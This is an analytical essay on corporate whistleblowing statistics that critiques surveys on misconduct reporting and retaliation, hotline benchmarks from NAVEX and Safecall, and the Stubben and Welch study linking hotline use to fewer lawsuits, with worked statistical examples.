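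Ethisphere's 5% is the outlier at the low end. Its respondents work for organisations that chose to have their ethical culture measured, and those may well have less misconduct. Their employers also commissioned the survey, and some respondents may not have believed that it was anonymous. Another 9% were unsure or declined to answer. Ethisphere adds them to the 5% for its headline figure that 15% of employees witness misconduct, and from that calculates up to 75 unreported acts a year per 1,000 employees. If only the people who said they saw misconduct are counted, the figure is 25.

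About 3% of Ethisphere's respondents appear to be unwilling to report because they fear retaliation. Ethisphere states that the figure is 43% of employees, but 93% of its respondents said they would report, so the 43% must be a share of the other 7%.

Reporting rates also vary by country. ECI found that 49% of witnesses in Japan reported what they saw, compared with 90% in India. ECI said that reporting worldwide had reached a record 72%, up from 68% in 2020, but the 2020 figure is a median of 10 countries and the later one a median of 42. In countries surveyed both times, reporting fell from 76% to 63% in China and from 71% to 62% in the United States, so the record may reflect the added countries more than any change in behaviour.

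The online panels also included an unusually high share of managers. In the American part of the 2020 survey, 12% of respondents said they belonged to top management and only 44% said they were not managers. Top managers reported misconduct far more often than non-managers (95% against 64%) and perceived retaliation twice as often (92% against 45%). ECI weighted the answers by age, sex, race and region, which would not correct for an excess of managers. For a company whose staff are mostly not managers, the non-manager rates of 64% for reporting and 45% for retaliation are better benchmarks for that year than the headline rates of 86% and 79%.

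### Saying one would report and doing it

A large majority of employees say they would report misconduct, but half or fewer of those who see it report it. Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* puts these shares at over 85% and under half, and Ethisphere's 2024 figures are 93% and 50%. Gallup found that nine in ten employees intended to report, but only four in ten of those who knew of unethical behaviour had done so.

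In the 2024 Ethisphere data, witnesses who stayed silent cited doubt that anyone would take corrective action as often as fear of retaliation, the usual explanation (48% each). A third said the person responsible was senior. In ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), 24% of employees did not trust that their report would stay confidential.

But the two percentages come from different groups, because all employees can say whether they would report misconduct and only witnesses can say whether they did. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 have seen misconduct. Of the 950 who have not, 95% say they would report it. Of the 50 witnesses, half say they would, and those 25 do. The survey would then show that 93% of staff are willing to report and 50% of witnesses report, which is Ethisphere's result, even though every witness did what they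 said they would. The gap would exist only because witnesses are warier than their colleagues, perhaps because misconduct is concentrated in departments where people have good reason to be wary.

Some people surely overestimate their own courage, but comparing two percentages from one survey can't separate that explanation from the other. To find out how many people overestimate it, a researcher would have to ask people what they would do if they saw misconduct, then follow the same people until some of them saw it.

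Academic researchers have instead studied the gap by testing whether the same factors predict both intention and action. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. Features of the workplace best predicted retaliation.

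This weakens the case for relying on hypothetical questions, which most studies of internal reporting use. A person answering a questionnaire has a short description of the misconduct and can respond to whatever it emphasises. A real witness also has incomplete evidence, a mortgage and a history with the people involved, which may outweigh the factors the researchers measured. If so, a campaign designed around what raises *intention* could improve a company's survey results without producing many more reports.

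In Gallup's data, employees who strongly agreed that their employer would do what is right if they raised a concern reported at a rate 24 percentage points higher than other employees. Trust may encourage people to report, but a good experience of reporting also builds trust, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two effects.

### How far to trust self-reported retaliation

According to ECI, 46% of reporters worldwide said they had experienced retaliation after at least one of their reports. This figure reflects reporters' perceptions, which nobody checked, and most of the common forms of retaliation are hard to check. In the American data for 2023, the most common forms were being ignored by colleagues (25%), being ignored by a supervisor (24%), getting unfavourable work (24%), verbal abuse from colleagues (23%) and exclusion by a supervisor from decisions or activities (21%).

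The rate could be too high for several reasons. Supervisors ignore people and hand out unpopular work for many reasons, and someone who has just reported a colleague is likely to connect such treatment to the report. ECI's reports don't compare reporters with similar employees who did not report, so they don't show how much worse reporters fared. Managers can also harm a reporter without meaning to. Ethisphere observes that some deliberately keep their distance from a reporter to avoid conflict, and that the reporter often experiences this as ostracism.

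Careless answers may also inflate the figures. In the 2020 American data, the shares for ten forms of retaliation all fell between 19% and 24%. Damaged property was reported as often as a poor performance review, which is hard to believe. People who click through an online survey without reading it would produce similar shares for every item.

ECI also changed the answers respondents could choose from. Until 2017, they could answer only yes or no. In 2020, they could answer "yes, after every report", "yes, after some of the reports" or "no". The American rate jumped from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020. The pandemic and the second "yes" option may each explain part of the jump. ECI's later report, which uses the list of specific types, puts the American figure for 2020 at 66%.

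Other features of the surveys make the retaliation rate too low. ECI surveys only people who currently have a job, so it leaves out anyone who was fired for reporting and is still unemployed. Dismissal is the most serious common form of retaliation, so the survey misses the worst cases more often than the mild ones. Employees also may never learn that their company denied them a promotion because of a report. ECI says that retaliation usually starts within three weeks but can continue for 12 months or longer, so a person who reported last month may not have experienced all of it yet.

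The retaliation rate counts only people who reported, so its largest downward error may come from leaving out those who judged, perhaps correctly, that reporting was too dangerous. For example, 100 witnesses might be split evenly between decent departments, where 10% of reporters suffer retaliation, and bad ones, where 70% do. If 45 witnesses in the decent departments report but only 15 in the bad ones do, retaliation hits about 15 of the 60 reporters, or 25%. If all 100 reported, the rate would be 40%.

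We don't know how far these errors offset each other, so the true rate could be above or below 46%. The figure is still useful as a measure of what reporters experienced and what their colleagues will hear about. Trends are harder to use because, ECI argues, retaliation tends to rise and fall with reporting. In the United States both rates fell between 2020 and 2023, and employees who work on the road, for example at clients' sites, had the highest reporting (78%) and retaliation (74%) rates of any location.

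That is weak evidence for a general rule. The sample included 261 people who worked on the road, and the published rates imply that only about 114 of them saw misconduct and reported it. People who worked on the road also saw more misconduct than others, and someone who makes more reports has more chances to suffer retaliation. ECI also found that employees who report in more places suffer more retaliation, but the retaliation could come first, since it gives a person a reason to complain somewhere else.

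An employer can check for retaliation better than a survey can, at least when it knows the reporters' names. Ethisphere recommends comparing their performance ratings, bonuses, promotions and shifts with those of suitable peers, which provides the baseline that ECI's figures lack. It also suggests that an investigator call them two to six weeks after the case closes, and again at about two months. These calls may reveal ostracism that personnel files don't record.

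### Which route people take

Employees who report misconduct most often tell their supervisor. *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022), a brief by the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics for staff of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, gives ECI's breakdown from November 2021. Of those who reported, 44% told their supervisor, 27% another manager, 25% the ethics or compliance department and 24% human resources. Seventy percent reported within a week.

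That breakdown has no separate figure for hotlines, but Ethisphere asked about them directly. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Where employees reported misconduct | Share of reporters |
|---|---|
| Immediate manager | 60% |
| Human resources | 36% |
| Manager's manager | 21% |
| Compliance and ethics staff | 14% |
| Compliance helpline | 11% |
| Web reporting portal | 7% |
| Internal audit | 4% |
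| Board or a board committee | 3% |
| Ombudsman | 1% |
| Other | 10% |

Ethisphere concludes that employees report to managers six times as often as to hotlines, but it counts only the phone line as a hotline. With the web portal included, between 11% and 18% of reporters used a hotline, depending on how many used both the phone line and the portal, so reporters went to managers three to six times as often. The shares for all routes add up to 167%, so the average reporter tried about 1.7 routes.

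An older survey, of 2,100 employees of Fortune 500 companies in 2012, had similar results. According to the law firm Davis Polk, most of those who reported misconduct went first to a supervisor or higher management, 11% contacted a hotline, and 1% went outside the company first.

ACFE's fraud survey, which covers only frauds that examiners investigated, seems to contradict this. In the 2024 edition, 53% of tips came through a formal mechanism and 47% did not. In the 2026 edition, 32% of the people who bypassed formal mechanisms first told a direct supervisor. If the share of tips that bypassed them was still 47%, supervisors received about 15% of fraud tips (0.32 × 0.47), far fewer than hotlines did.

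The two kinds of survey measure different things. Customers and vendors, who have no supervisor at the company, supply about a third of fraud tips. Fraud is also more serious than most of what employees call misconduct, and a witness may want more distance from it. Fraud examiners never hear about small matters that supervisors settle on the spot. Hotlines are therefore a minor route for reporting misconduct in general, but apparently a major one for the frauds that lead to an investigation, and boards care more about those cases.

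### Reports that nobody writes down

A conversation with a supervisor often leaves no record. NAVEX found that organisations that track reports from all routes record 2.36 per 100 employees a year, compared with 1.06 at organisations that track only phone and web reports. If the two groups were otherwise alike, more than half of all recorded reports would arrive by routes other than the hotline. But a company that logs conversations may also encourage people to speak up.

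NAVEX's more thorough clients recorded 2.36 reports per 100 employees, far fewer than ECI's worldwide survey implies. In that survey, 65% of employees said they saw misconduct and 72% of those said they reported it, which would mean that about 47 in every 100 employees reported something in the past year, about 20 times NAVEX's figure. Ethisphere's rates imply only 2.5 reporters per 100 employees, which is close to NAVEX's figure.

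The close match may arise because companies that can afford a hotline service or a culture assessment are probably similar to one another, though it could also be luck. ECI's figure probably differs because its list of 26 types picks up a lot of minor conduct, and because supervisors who hear about such conduct don't log it. Not logging it is mostly sensible, but it prevents a compliance department from seeing whether five teams have complained about the same contractor, the kind of pattern that ADT missed. An employer can fix part of this problem cheaply by giving supervisors a short form for passing on anything that might break the law or the code of conduct.

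### People who went to the SEC

The SEC pays awards to people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In its annual reports from around 2020, it said that between three quarters and four fifths of the recipients who worked or had worked for the company had raised the concern internally before going to the SEC, or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it.

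This figure covers only people who eventually went to the SEC and whose information led to a large penalty. Like the sentencing records, it leaves out the cases that companies fixed themselves. That makes it weak evidence for the advocates of hotlines who cite it to show that employees are loyal and give the company a chance, and for the critics who cite it to show that internal channels fail.

The wording is also broad enough to cover a person who said nothing because the boss already knew, and it doesn't separate hotline reports from conversations with a supervisor. Recipients have some reason to mention internal reports, because the SEC's rules allow a larger award to someone who used the company's own compliance system. The figure does support the narrower claim that in most cases where an insider helped the SEC win a large penalty, someone responsible at the company had heard about the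 problem before the regulator did, or the insider believed they had.

### Is a low share a weakness?

For most employees, then, the hotline is a second route, for when their supervisor is involved in the misconduct or has heard about it and done nothing. An employee who sees a minor breach and has a fair boss gains little from using the hotline, because the boss knows the people involved and can often fix the problem the same day.

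Employees seem to trust their own manager more than the organisation to prevent retaliation. In the Ethisphere data, 87% believed that their manager follows the policy against retaliation, while 77% believed that the organisation would enforce it. But supervisors are involved in two of the most common forms of retaliation that ECI recorded, and 11% of the employees in Ethisphere's data who saw misconduct but didn't report it said that their leader preferred to keep issues within the team.

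The share of reports that arrive by hotline can't show whether employees with a bad supervisor are using the hotline. Suppose two companies each have 100 witnesses, 80 with a supervisor who would act and 20 with a supervisor who is the culprit.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses with a good supervisor who tell the supervisor | 80 | 70 |
| Witnesses with a good supervisor who use the hotline | 0 | 10 |
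| Witnesses with a guilty supervisor who use the hotline | 10 | 0 |
| Witnesses who stay silent | 10 | 20 |
| Hotline's share of all reports | 11% | 13% |

Company B's hotline receives a higher share of reports than company A's, but it is the worse hotline because all of those reports would have reached a good supervisor anyway. Company A's hotline brought in ten reports that would otherwise have been lost, so its 11% share is not a weakness. Doubling company B's share with more of the same kind of reports would achieve very little.

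A hotline may also help people who never use it. ECI states that employees are most likely to report misconduct when a helpline is available, even though they prefer to tell someone they know. Supervisors have more reason to take a complaint seriously if they know the employee can go over their heads. This explanation is plausible, but ECI's evidence for it is weak. Its programme measures depend on what employees know their company has, and someone who has just reported misconduct is more likely to have found out that a hotline exists.

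A low share of reports through the hotline is a bad sign if witnesses also stay silent when their supervisor is responsible or does nothing. ECI and Ethisphere don't publish reporting rates for witnesses whose own supervisor was responsible, but an employer can ask in its own staff survey. The survey only needs to ask whether the respondent saw misconduct, whether their supervisor was involved, whom they told first, and what they did if nothing happened. The key result is the proportion of witnesses with a guilty or inactive supervisor who reached somebody outside that supervisor's control. In a small company the answers may identify people, so an outside firm should collect them and report only totals.

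## Reading hotline statistics

A company that records the reports it receives can compare its figures with other companies'. The largest public benchmark comes from NAVEX, the vendor behind the European medians discussed earlier. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. NAVEX sells the hotline systems that produce these records, as well as custom versions of the benchmark, so it profits when a company decides its figures need attention. But it publishes its formulas and several years of results, so outsiders can check many of its conclusions.

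| Measure | How NAVEX calculates it | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | All reports ÷ employees × 100 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Accounting share | Accounting reports ÷ all reports | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Anonymous share | Reports without a name ÷ all reports | 54% | 55% |
| Follow-up rate | Anonymous reports whose author came back at least once ÷ all anonymous reports | 26% | 31% |
| Substantiation rate | Allegations upheld wholly or partly ÷ allegations upheld or rejected | 46% | 44% |
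| Case closure time | Calendar days from receipt to closure | 21 | 28 |

All of these figures except the accounting share are medians. NAVEX calculates each organisation's figure and takes the middle one, so an organisation with 50,000 reports counts no more than one with ten. For the accounting share, NAVEX pools all 2.37 million reports, so the biggest organisations dominate the result. The two methods can give very different answers. Dividing all reports by all employees gives 3.1 per 100, nearly twice the median, because some organisations have very high rates.

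### Reports per 100 employees

The formula includes every report, however trivial. About 8% are questions rather than allegations, and about 10% come from customers, suppliers and other outsiders. A retailer with millions of customers could therefore have a high reporting rate even if its staff rarely report anything.

A high reporting rate can reflect misconduct, trust in the hotline or thorough record-keeping, and vendors tend to credit trust. NAVEX calls it a positive finding that fewer organisations now receive under 0.5 reports per 100 employees. *The state of speak‑up culture in 2026* (2026), an article from the British vendor Safecall, states that high reporting more often signals trust in the channels than an increase in misconduct. Safecall's data report, *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), is more careful and states that whether a rise in reports of fraud, harassment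 and bullying reflects more misconduct or more willingness to report "remains an open question".

The normal range is also wide. The middle half of the organisations in NAVEX's data received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees, and a tenth received more than 13.6. The median was 1.19 at publicly traded companies and 1.94 at private ones. A publicly traded company with a rate of 1.2 is therefore typical for that group, though well below the overall median.

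### The ten-report floor

NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so an organisation with *N* employees appears in the data only if its rate is at least 1,000 ÷ *N* reports per 100 employees. At the median rate, an organisation needs about 606 employees to reach ten reports.

The last column of the next table gives the chance that a firm with the median rate receives at least ten reports in a given year, assuming that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate. The number of reports then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly *k* reports is λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!, where λ is the expected number.

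| Employees | Lowest rate in the data | Reports expected at the median rate | Chance of reaching ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.2% |
| 300 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3% |
| 606 | 1.65 | 10.0 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 97% |
| 2,499 | 0.4 | 41.2 | Almost 100% |

Suppose 1,000 firms of 300 people all have exactly the median rate. In a typical year, about 30 of them would reach ten reports by chance and enter the data, each with a rate of at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees. The other 970 would be missing. Small firms would therefore appear to have at least twice the median rate.

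In NAVEX's results, organisations with up to 2,499 employees had a median of 3.27 reports per 100 employees, while the medians of the five larger size groups were all between 1.01 and 1.24. The smallest group also had the highest median a year earlier, at 3.11, according to NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025).

The floor probably explains much of this gap, but perhaps not all, since a firm of 2,000 people needs only 0.5 reports per 100 employees to be included in the data. Small organisations may also write down more conversations, or have more customers per employee. A separate figure for firms with 1,500 to 2,499 employees, where the floor makes little difference, would help show how much of the gap it explains. Until there is one, the benchmark of 3.27 reports per 100 employees gives a 200-person firm that receives two reports a year no reason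 to think it is doing badly.

The ten-report floor can distort trends too. A company whose reports fall from 12 to 8 disappears from the data, so it no longer pulls the median down. NAVEX's appendix illustrates this kind of error with nine invented values that average 0.5. The values then fall, three of them to zero, and the true average drops to 0.37. If an analyst leaves out the zeros, the average appears to rise to 0.55. The appendix doesn't mention the floor, but the floor could cause the same error. About 13% of the organisations in NAVEX's 2023 data were missing from its 2024 data, presumably because they had left NAVEX or received fewer than ten reports.

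### Comparing unlike companies

Safecall's clients, about 1,200 organisations, made one report per 365 employees in 2025. That is 0.27 per 100, a sixth of NAVEX's median. Safecall counts only reports made through its own phone line, web portal and email, not those its clients receive directly, so the gap doesn't show that people at these organisations speak up a sixth as often. A manager at the discount retailer Poundland, a client, told Safecall that around 20% of the company's reports come through Safecall. If that share were typical, the full rate would be about 1.4 per 100, close to NAVEX's median, but one client isn't enough to show that it is.

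Safecall's reporting rates also vary by industry, from one report per 125 employees at airports and airlines to one per 1,000 at technology and pharmaceutical companies. A software firm with a typical rate for its industry would therefore seem to receive unusually few reports if it compared itself with the overall average. Safecall warns that these figures measure use of its service, not misconduct.

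### What the reports are about

NAVEX sorts reports into 24 types, which it groups into six categories. In 2025, 48% of reports were about workplace conduct, such as harassment and incivility, and 35% were about business integrity, which includes bribery, data privacy and, for hospitals, the quality of care. Only 2.3% were about accounting, the subject that section 301 covers.

A percentage like this depends on how many other reports come in. Two accounting reports make up 20% of the total at a company that receives ten reports and 2% at one that receives 100. NAVEX found that accounting had its largest share at the organisations with the lowest report volume. It raised the question of how those organisations explain the purpose of their hotline to staff.

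Classification is a bigger problem. Three catch-all types, "other human resources", "other business integrity" and plain "other", make up 54% of all reports. "Other business integrity" alone grew from 14.5% in 2022 to 23.1% in 2025. With so many reports in these types, a fall in a specific type may only reflect a change in labelling. Conflicts of interest fell from 7.9% of reports in 2022 to 4.0% in 2025, but NAVEX launched a separate product for disclosing them in 2023 and thinks this may explain part of the decline.

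NAVEX also publishes a median accounting share of 4.26%, but this is probably not a better benchmark for an ordinary company than the pooled 2.3%. The median share for insider trading is 0.61%, although only about 700 reports, or 0.03% of the total, concerned insider trading. At most about 700 of the 4,052 organisations can have received one, so the median across all of them would be zero. NAVEX must therefore have left out organisations with no insider trading reports. If it did the same for accounting, 4.26% is too high for a typical company.

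### A year without an accounting report

A board may be pleased, or worried, to learn that nobody reported an accounting problem last year. For most companies this is weak evidence either way. A firm of 1,000 people with the median rate expects 16 or 17 reports a year. If 2.28% of them concern accounting, which is the pooled share before rounding, it expects 16.5 × 0.0228, or about 0.38 accounting reports. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of receiving none is

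P(0) = e^(−0.38) ≈ 0.69

So a firm with an ordinary hotline receives no accounting report in roughly two years out of three. Even with the 4.26% share, it would receive none in about half the years.

Suppose a director thinks there is a 50% chance that the hotline is so bad that no accounting report would ever get through. After one silent year, the director should raise that estimate only to 59% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.69)). The chance of an ordinary hotline staying silent every year falls below 5% only after eight years.

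A year with no reports on *any* subject is much stronger evidence, because a 1,000-person firm that expects 16 or 17 reports would almost never have such a year. But the strength of this evidence depends on the expected rate. At Safecall's rate for technology companies, the same firm would expect one report a year through the vendor and would receive none in 37% of years.

Real reports also cluster, which the Poisson calculation ignores. Several people may report the same manager, and a compliance manager at the delivery company DPD UK told Safecall that reports regularly spike after major media stories. For a given average, clustering makes years with no reports more common and ordinary year-to-year changes larger. Even without clustering, the firm in the example could receive from 9 to 25 reports in a normal year, so a rise from 12 to 20 may be chance.

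### Anonymous reports and whether their authors return

In NAVEX's data, 55% of reports at the median organisation were anonymous. A high share can be a sign of fear, but it also depends on the channel. The median was 71% for web reports, 50% for phone reports and 3% for the rest, mostly conversations. Suppose a company receives 100 web reports, 71 of them anonymous. If nothing changes the next year except that it starts recording 50 conversations, one or two of them anonymous, its anonymous share falls from 71% to about 48%, even though its staff are just as afraid.

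Safecall's overall anonymity rate of 56% is not equivalent to NAVEX's 55%, because Safecall has a third option between anonymous and named. This option, which Safecall calls semi-anonymous, protects the reporter while letting the employer follow up. Of Safecall's reports, 19% were semi-anonymous and 25% were named. The two vendors' figures for individual channels are easier to compare. At Safecall, 63% of web reports and 49% of phone reports were anonymous, fairly close to NAVEX's 71% and 50%.

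The follow-up rate is the share of anonymous reports for which the reporter returns to the system, where an investigator may have left a question. At the median organisation, the rate was 31% in 2025, up from 26% in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36%. So for about seven in ten anonymous reports at a typical organisation, the reporter never returns and the investigator can't get more information from them.

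A low follow-up rate may mean that nobody told reporters how to return or that they expected no answer. A high rate isn't necessarily good, since reporters may log in and find that nobody has replied. NAVEX counts each report once, however many times the reporter returns, and the rate doesn't measure whether the company replied. A company can check this by recording how many anonymous reporters received a question and how many answered it. NAVEX hopes that more follow-up will lead to more substantiated reports, but the substantiation rate for anonymous reports hardly changed in 2025.

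### Substantiation

The median substantiation rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may make weaker allegations, or investigators may be less able to confirm the same allegations without a witness to question. The true gap may be larger, because NAVEX excludes cases that closed with "insufficient information", and anonymous reports probably end this way more often. If investigators upheld 20 of 100 anonymous reports, rejected 40 and lacked the information to decide the other 40, the published rate would be 33% (20 out of 60) rather than 20%.

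This exclusion also makes the rate easy to manipulate. If a company upholds 44 allegations and rejects 56, its rate is 44%. If it relabels 20 of the rejected allegations as lacking information, its rate rises to 55% (44 out of 80), even though its investigations are no better. A company could also raise its rate by no longer recording petty grievances as allegations, since those are seldom upheld.

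Half of NAVEX's organisations had a rate between 28% and 62%, and some of that spread comes from small case counts. For a company that closes 15 cases a year, chance alone could produce a rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

Investigators upheld 16% of retaliation allegations, the lowest rate of all 24 types. NAVEX compares this with the overall 44%, but that figure is a median and the 16% is a pooled rate. The pooled rates for discrimination (32%) and harassment (45%) are fairer comparisons. A retaliation case depends on the accused person's motive, which is hard to prove, and the accused is usually a manager, whom an investigator may be reluctant to blame. Some reporters also mistake an ordinary decision for revenge. The 16% doesn't measure how much each of these factors contributes.

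Only 1.2% of reports alleged retaliation, whereas 46% of the reporters in ECI's worldwide survey said they had experienced it. The two groups differ, but a company with no retaliation reports should not assume it has no retaliation.

Pooled rates can also jump for no obvious reason. The pooled substantiation rate for accounting reports rose from 48% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, then fell to 46% in 2025, while the median organisation's rate was 50% in all three years. A few large organisations may have changed what they reported or how they classified it.

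### Case closure time

NAVEX's most prominent finding for 2025 is that case closure time rose by a third, from 21 to 28 days. To get these figures, it took the median closure time at each organisation and then the median of those. When it used each organisation's *mean* closure time instead, the result was 42 days in both years.

Both results can be true because the typical case took longer, while the very long cases that pull up the mean became less common. The share of organisations that typically closed a case in under ten days fell from 21% to 11%, and the share that typically took 100 days or more fell from 12% to 8%.

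The 2024 figure may also have been artificially low. In 2024, organisations closed 25% to 37% of cases in each category on the day they arrived, compared with 15% to 25% in 2025. NAVEX warns that many same-day closures are referrals, in which the compliance team passes the case to another department and marks it closed while the investigation continues. But this can't fully explain the increase in 2025, because same-day closures were about as rare in 2023, when the median was only 22 days. NAVEX suggests staff cuts, more complex cases and extra checks on the output of AI tools as possible causes, but acknowledges that it can't identify the cause from its data.

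The simplest way for a company to lower its mean case closure time is to close cases early. Leaving hard cases open also works, because the mean includes only closed cases. Suppose a company closes eight cases in 20 days each and leaves two open for over a year. Its mean closure time is 20 days. When it finally closes the other two after 400 days each, the mean for all ten rises to 96 days, so clearing the backlog makes its performance look worse. A board should therefore also ask how many cases are still open and how old they are.

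Some kinds of case also take longer than others. The median was 68 days for bribery and 23 for complaints about pay and benefits, so a company that receives more bribery reports will look slower even if its investigators are just as efficient.

### Combinations that deserve a closer look

Each measure can move for innocent reasons, but some of those reasons become less likely when two measures move together. The combinations below justify reading the case files, but none of them proves that anything is wrong.

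| Combination | What may be happening | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Few reports, but many employees say in a survey that they saw misconduct | Staff don't know or trust the hotline | Whom the witnesses told, and why some told nobody |
| Faster closure and a falling substantiation rate | Investigators are closing cases too early | A random sample of rejected cases |
| Faster closure and more same-day closures | The team is marking referrals as closed | Whether the other department finished the investigation |
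| A rising substantiation rate and more cases with "insufficient information" | Someone is relabelling rejected cases | Whether investigators tried to contact the reporter |
| More anonymous reports and fewer follow-ups, within the same channel | Reporters are afraid or don't expect an answer | Whether investigators asked questions, and how quickly |
| Many upheld cases and little action | Managers are ignoring the findings | Who decided on the outcome, and the rank of the accused |

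NAVEX's data give a rough benchmark for the last row. Organisations took no action in 14% of substantiated cases overall, but the figure was 36% among those with fewer than 2,500 employees. Some substantiated reports need no action, for example because the person responsible has already left, so a company should record the reason whenever it takes none.

In a small company, most of these combinations will eventually appear by chance. A board that receives ten reports a year would learn more from reading all ten files, with the reporters' names removed, than from comparing its percentages with other companies'.

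## Judging whether more internal reports lead to fewer lawsuits and fines

Researchers can better judge whether a high report volume is good or bad news by checking what later happened to the companies than by looking at hotline statistics alone. Stubben and Welch did this for over 1,000 listed American companies in a 2020 article in the Journal of Accounting Research. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits (those large enough to matter to investors), and the amounts involved were smaller.

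This is good evidence against the common fear that many reports mean a company is in trouble, but much weaker evidence that the reports prevented lawsuits against these companies.

### How the study worked

NAVEX gave Stubben and Welch nearly two million reports, without the text or anyone's name. They found that 54.9% concerned human resources matters such as harassment, 15.7% business integrity, 11.8% the misuse of company assets, 8.1% safety and only 0.7% accounting. NAVEX had not classified the rest.

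Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, describe three measures of how actively a company uses its hotline: the number of reports, the amount of information in each, and how often managers open the file. They then looked at the company's lawsuits and settlements over the next one and three years. Because these lawsuits came later, they are less likely to have caused the reports. The published article also covers government fines, using data from the research group Good Jobs First.

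In simplified form, the regression is:

later lawsuits = β × hotline use + effects of company characteristics + effects of industry and year + everything else

β measures how lawsuits differ between companies that are alike on the measured characteristics but use their hotlines to different degrees. The controls for industry and year are important because hotline use varies widely across both. NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a white paper about the study, shows that reports per 1,000 employees rose from 5.83 to 15.74 between 2004 and 2016. Utilities received 26.01 reports per 1,000 employees, and computer companies received 5.55. Without the controls, β would partly reflect differences between 2004 and 2016 and between utilities and computer companies.

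### How large the difference is

The percentages people quote come from a 2018 draft, which the researchers summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Each percentage is the difference associated with an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in hotline use.

| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
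|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

The 6.9% and 20.4% figures are draft estimates. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* quotes one-year figures of 3.8% and 9.1% for the same study. The draft covered just over 900 companies, and the published article covered over 1,000. The article's abstract gives the direction of the results but no percentages, so a precise figure would have to come from the article's tables.

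Suppose a company would normally have ten pending material lawsuits and $20 million in settlements over three years. At the draft's rates, hotline use one standard deviation higher would be associated with 9.3 lawsuits and $15.9 million in settlements.

One standard deviation is a big change, though. In the 2025 hotline benchmark, the middle half of organisations received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees. If rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is almost a fourfold increase. The company in the example would have to go from about 120 reports a year, typical for a listed company of its size, to about 460. This estimate is rough because the study used earlier data and its own measures of use.

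The company could not tell from its own record whether the change had worked. If lawsuits arrive independently and average ten per period, chance alone will produce anything from four to 17. If the change lowered the average to 9.3, the company would still have more lawsuits than an identical company with the quieter hotline about 39% of the time. A researcher would need about 320 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference.

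The researchers' summary of the draft doesn't give a margin of error for the 6.9%. If the result only just passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance, its 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 14%, or from no lawsuits avoided to 1.4 in the example. A more statistically significant result would have a narrower interval.

Dollar amounts are even harder to estimate because a few settlements and fines are enormous. In *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch on his Corporate Whistleblowing Research*, published by Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, Welch said that fines alone fall by more than $5 million to $6 million between the lowest tenth of companies by hotline use and the next tenth. If there were 1,000 companies, each tenth would contain 100, so a single $550 million fine could create a gap of that size in any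 one year by raising one tenth's average by $5.5 million.

### Why the direction is informative

The result could easily have gone the other way. The table shows three invented companies that fix every problem their staff report.

| Company | Problems | Share reported | Reports | Problems left to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| C | 400 | 10% | 40 | 360 |

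Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits. We would expect this if most companies differed as A and B do, mainly in how readily staff report problems. If they differed as A and C do, mainly in how much goes wrong, those with more reports would have faced more lawsuits. Among the companies studied, differences in willingness to report, or in something that goes along with it, must therefore have outweighed differences in the amount of misconduct.

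Differences in misconduct still affect the estimate, making the benefit of a busy hotline look smaller. If they were the only source of error, the true benefit would be larger than 6.9%. Welch told Constantine Cannon that he had expected more reports to mean more problems.

But a board can't tell from this average whether its own company is B or C. The average is also little help in interpreting a sudden jump in reports at one company, where the most likely cause may be a new problem.

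Stubben and Welch's second argument against reading reports as a sign of trouble is that they found no association between hotline use and external reports to regulators. If the busy hotlines were at worse companies, they would have expected external reports to rise with hotline use. This is weak support because external reports are rare. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, a review of the literature, cite a count of 770 external reports of financial misconduct at listed American companies from 2004 to 2014. That is about 70 a year across the whole stock market, so a study of 1,000 companies could easily miss a real relationship. The lack of an association also fits poorly with the theory that hotlines settle complaints before they leave the company, since busier hotlines should then go with fewer external reports.

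### What else could produce the result

Good management could explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits. The study found that companies with busy hotlines were older and more profitable. Fast-growing companies, companies whose managers are hard to remove and companies with signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. Pelletier (2019), in *Whistleblower Hotlines*, quotes a later draft that adds companies with weak internal controls to that list. Competent managers promote the hotline, but they also train supervisors, fix hazards and keep their accounts in order, so their companies would attract fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports.

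The regression removes the part of this problem that its control variables capture. The rest follows a simple rule:

measured difference = true effect of hotline use + (effect of management on lawsuits × difference in management that goes with hotline use)

The study could find fewer lawsuits at companies with more hotline use even if the hotline had no effect, because those companies may be better managed in ways that public accounts do not reveal. Suppose companies one standard deviation higher in hotline use are 0.3 standard deviations better managed, and each standard deviation of better management prevents 23% of lawsuits. The study would then find 0.3 × 23% = 6.9% fewer lawsuits. Both numbers are invented but plausible. A small association from observational data is always open to this objection, however many reports the database contains.

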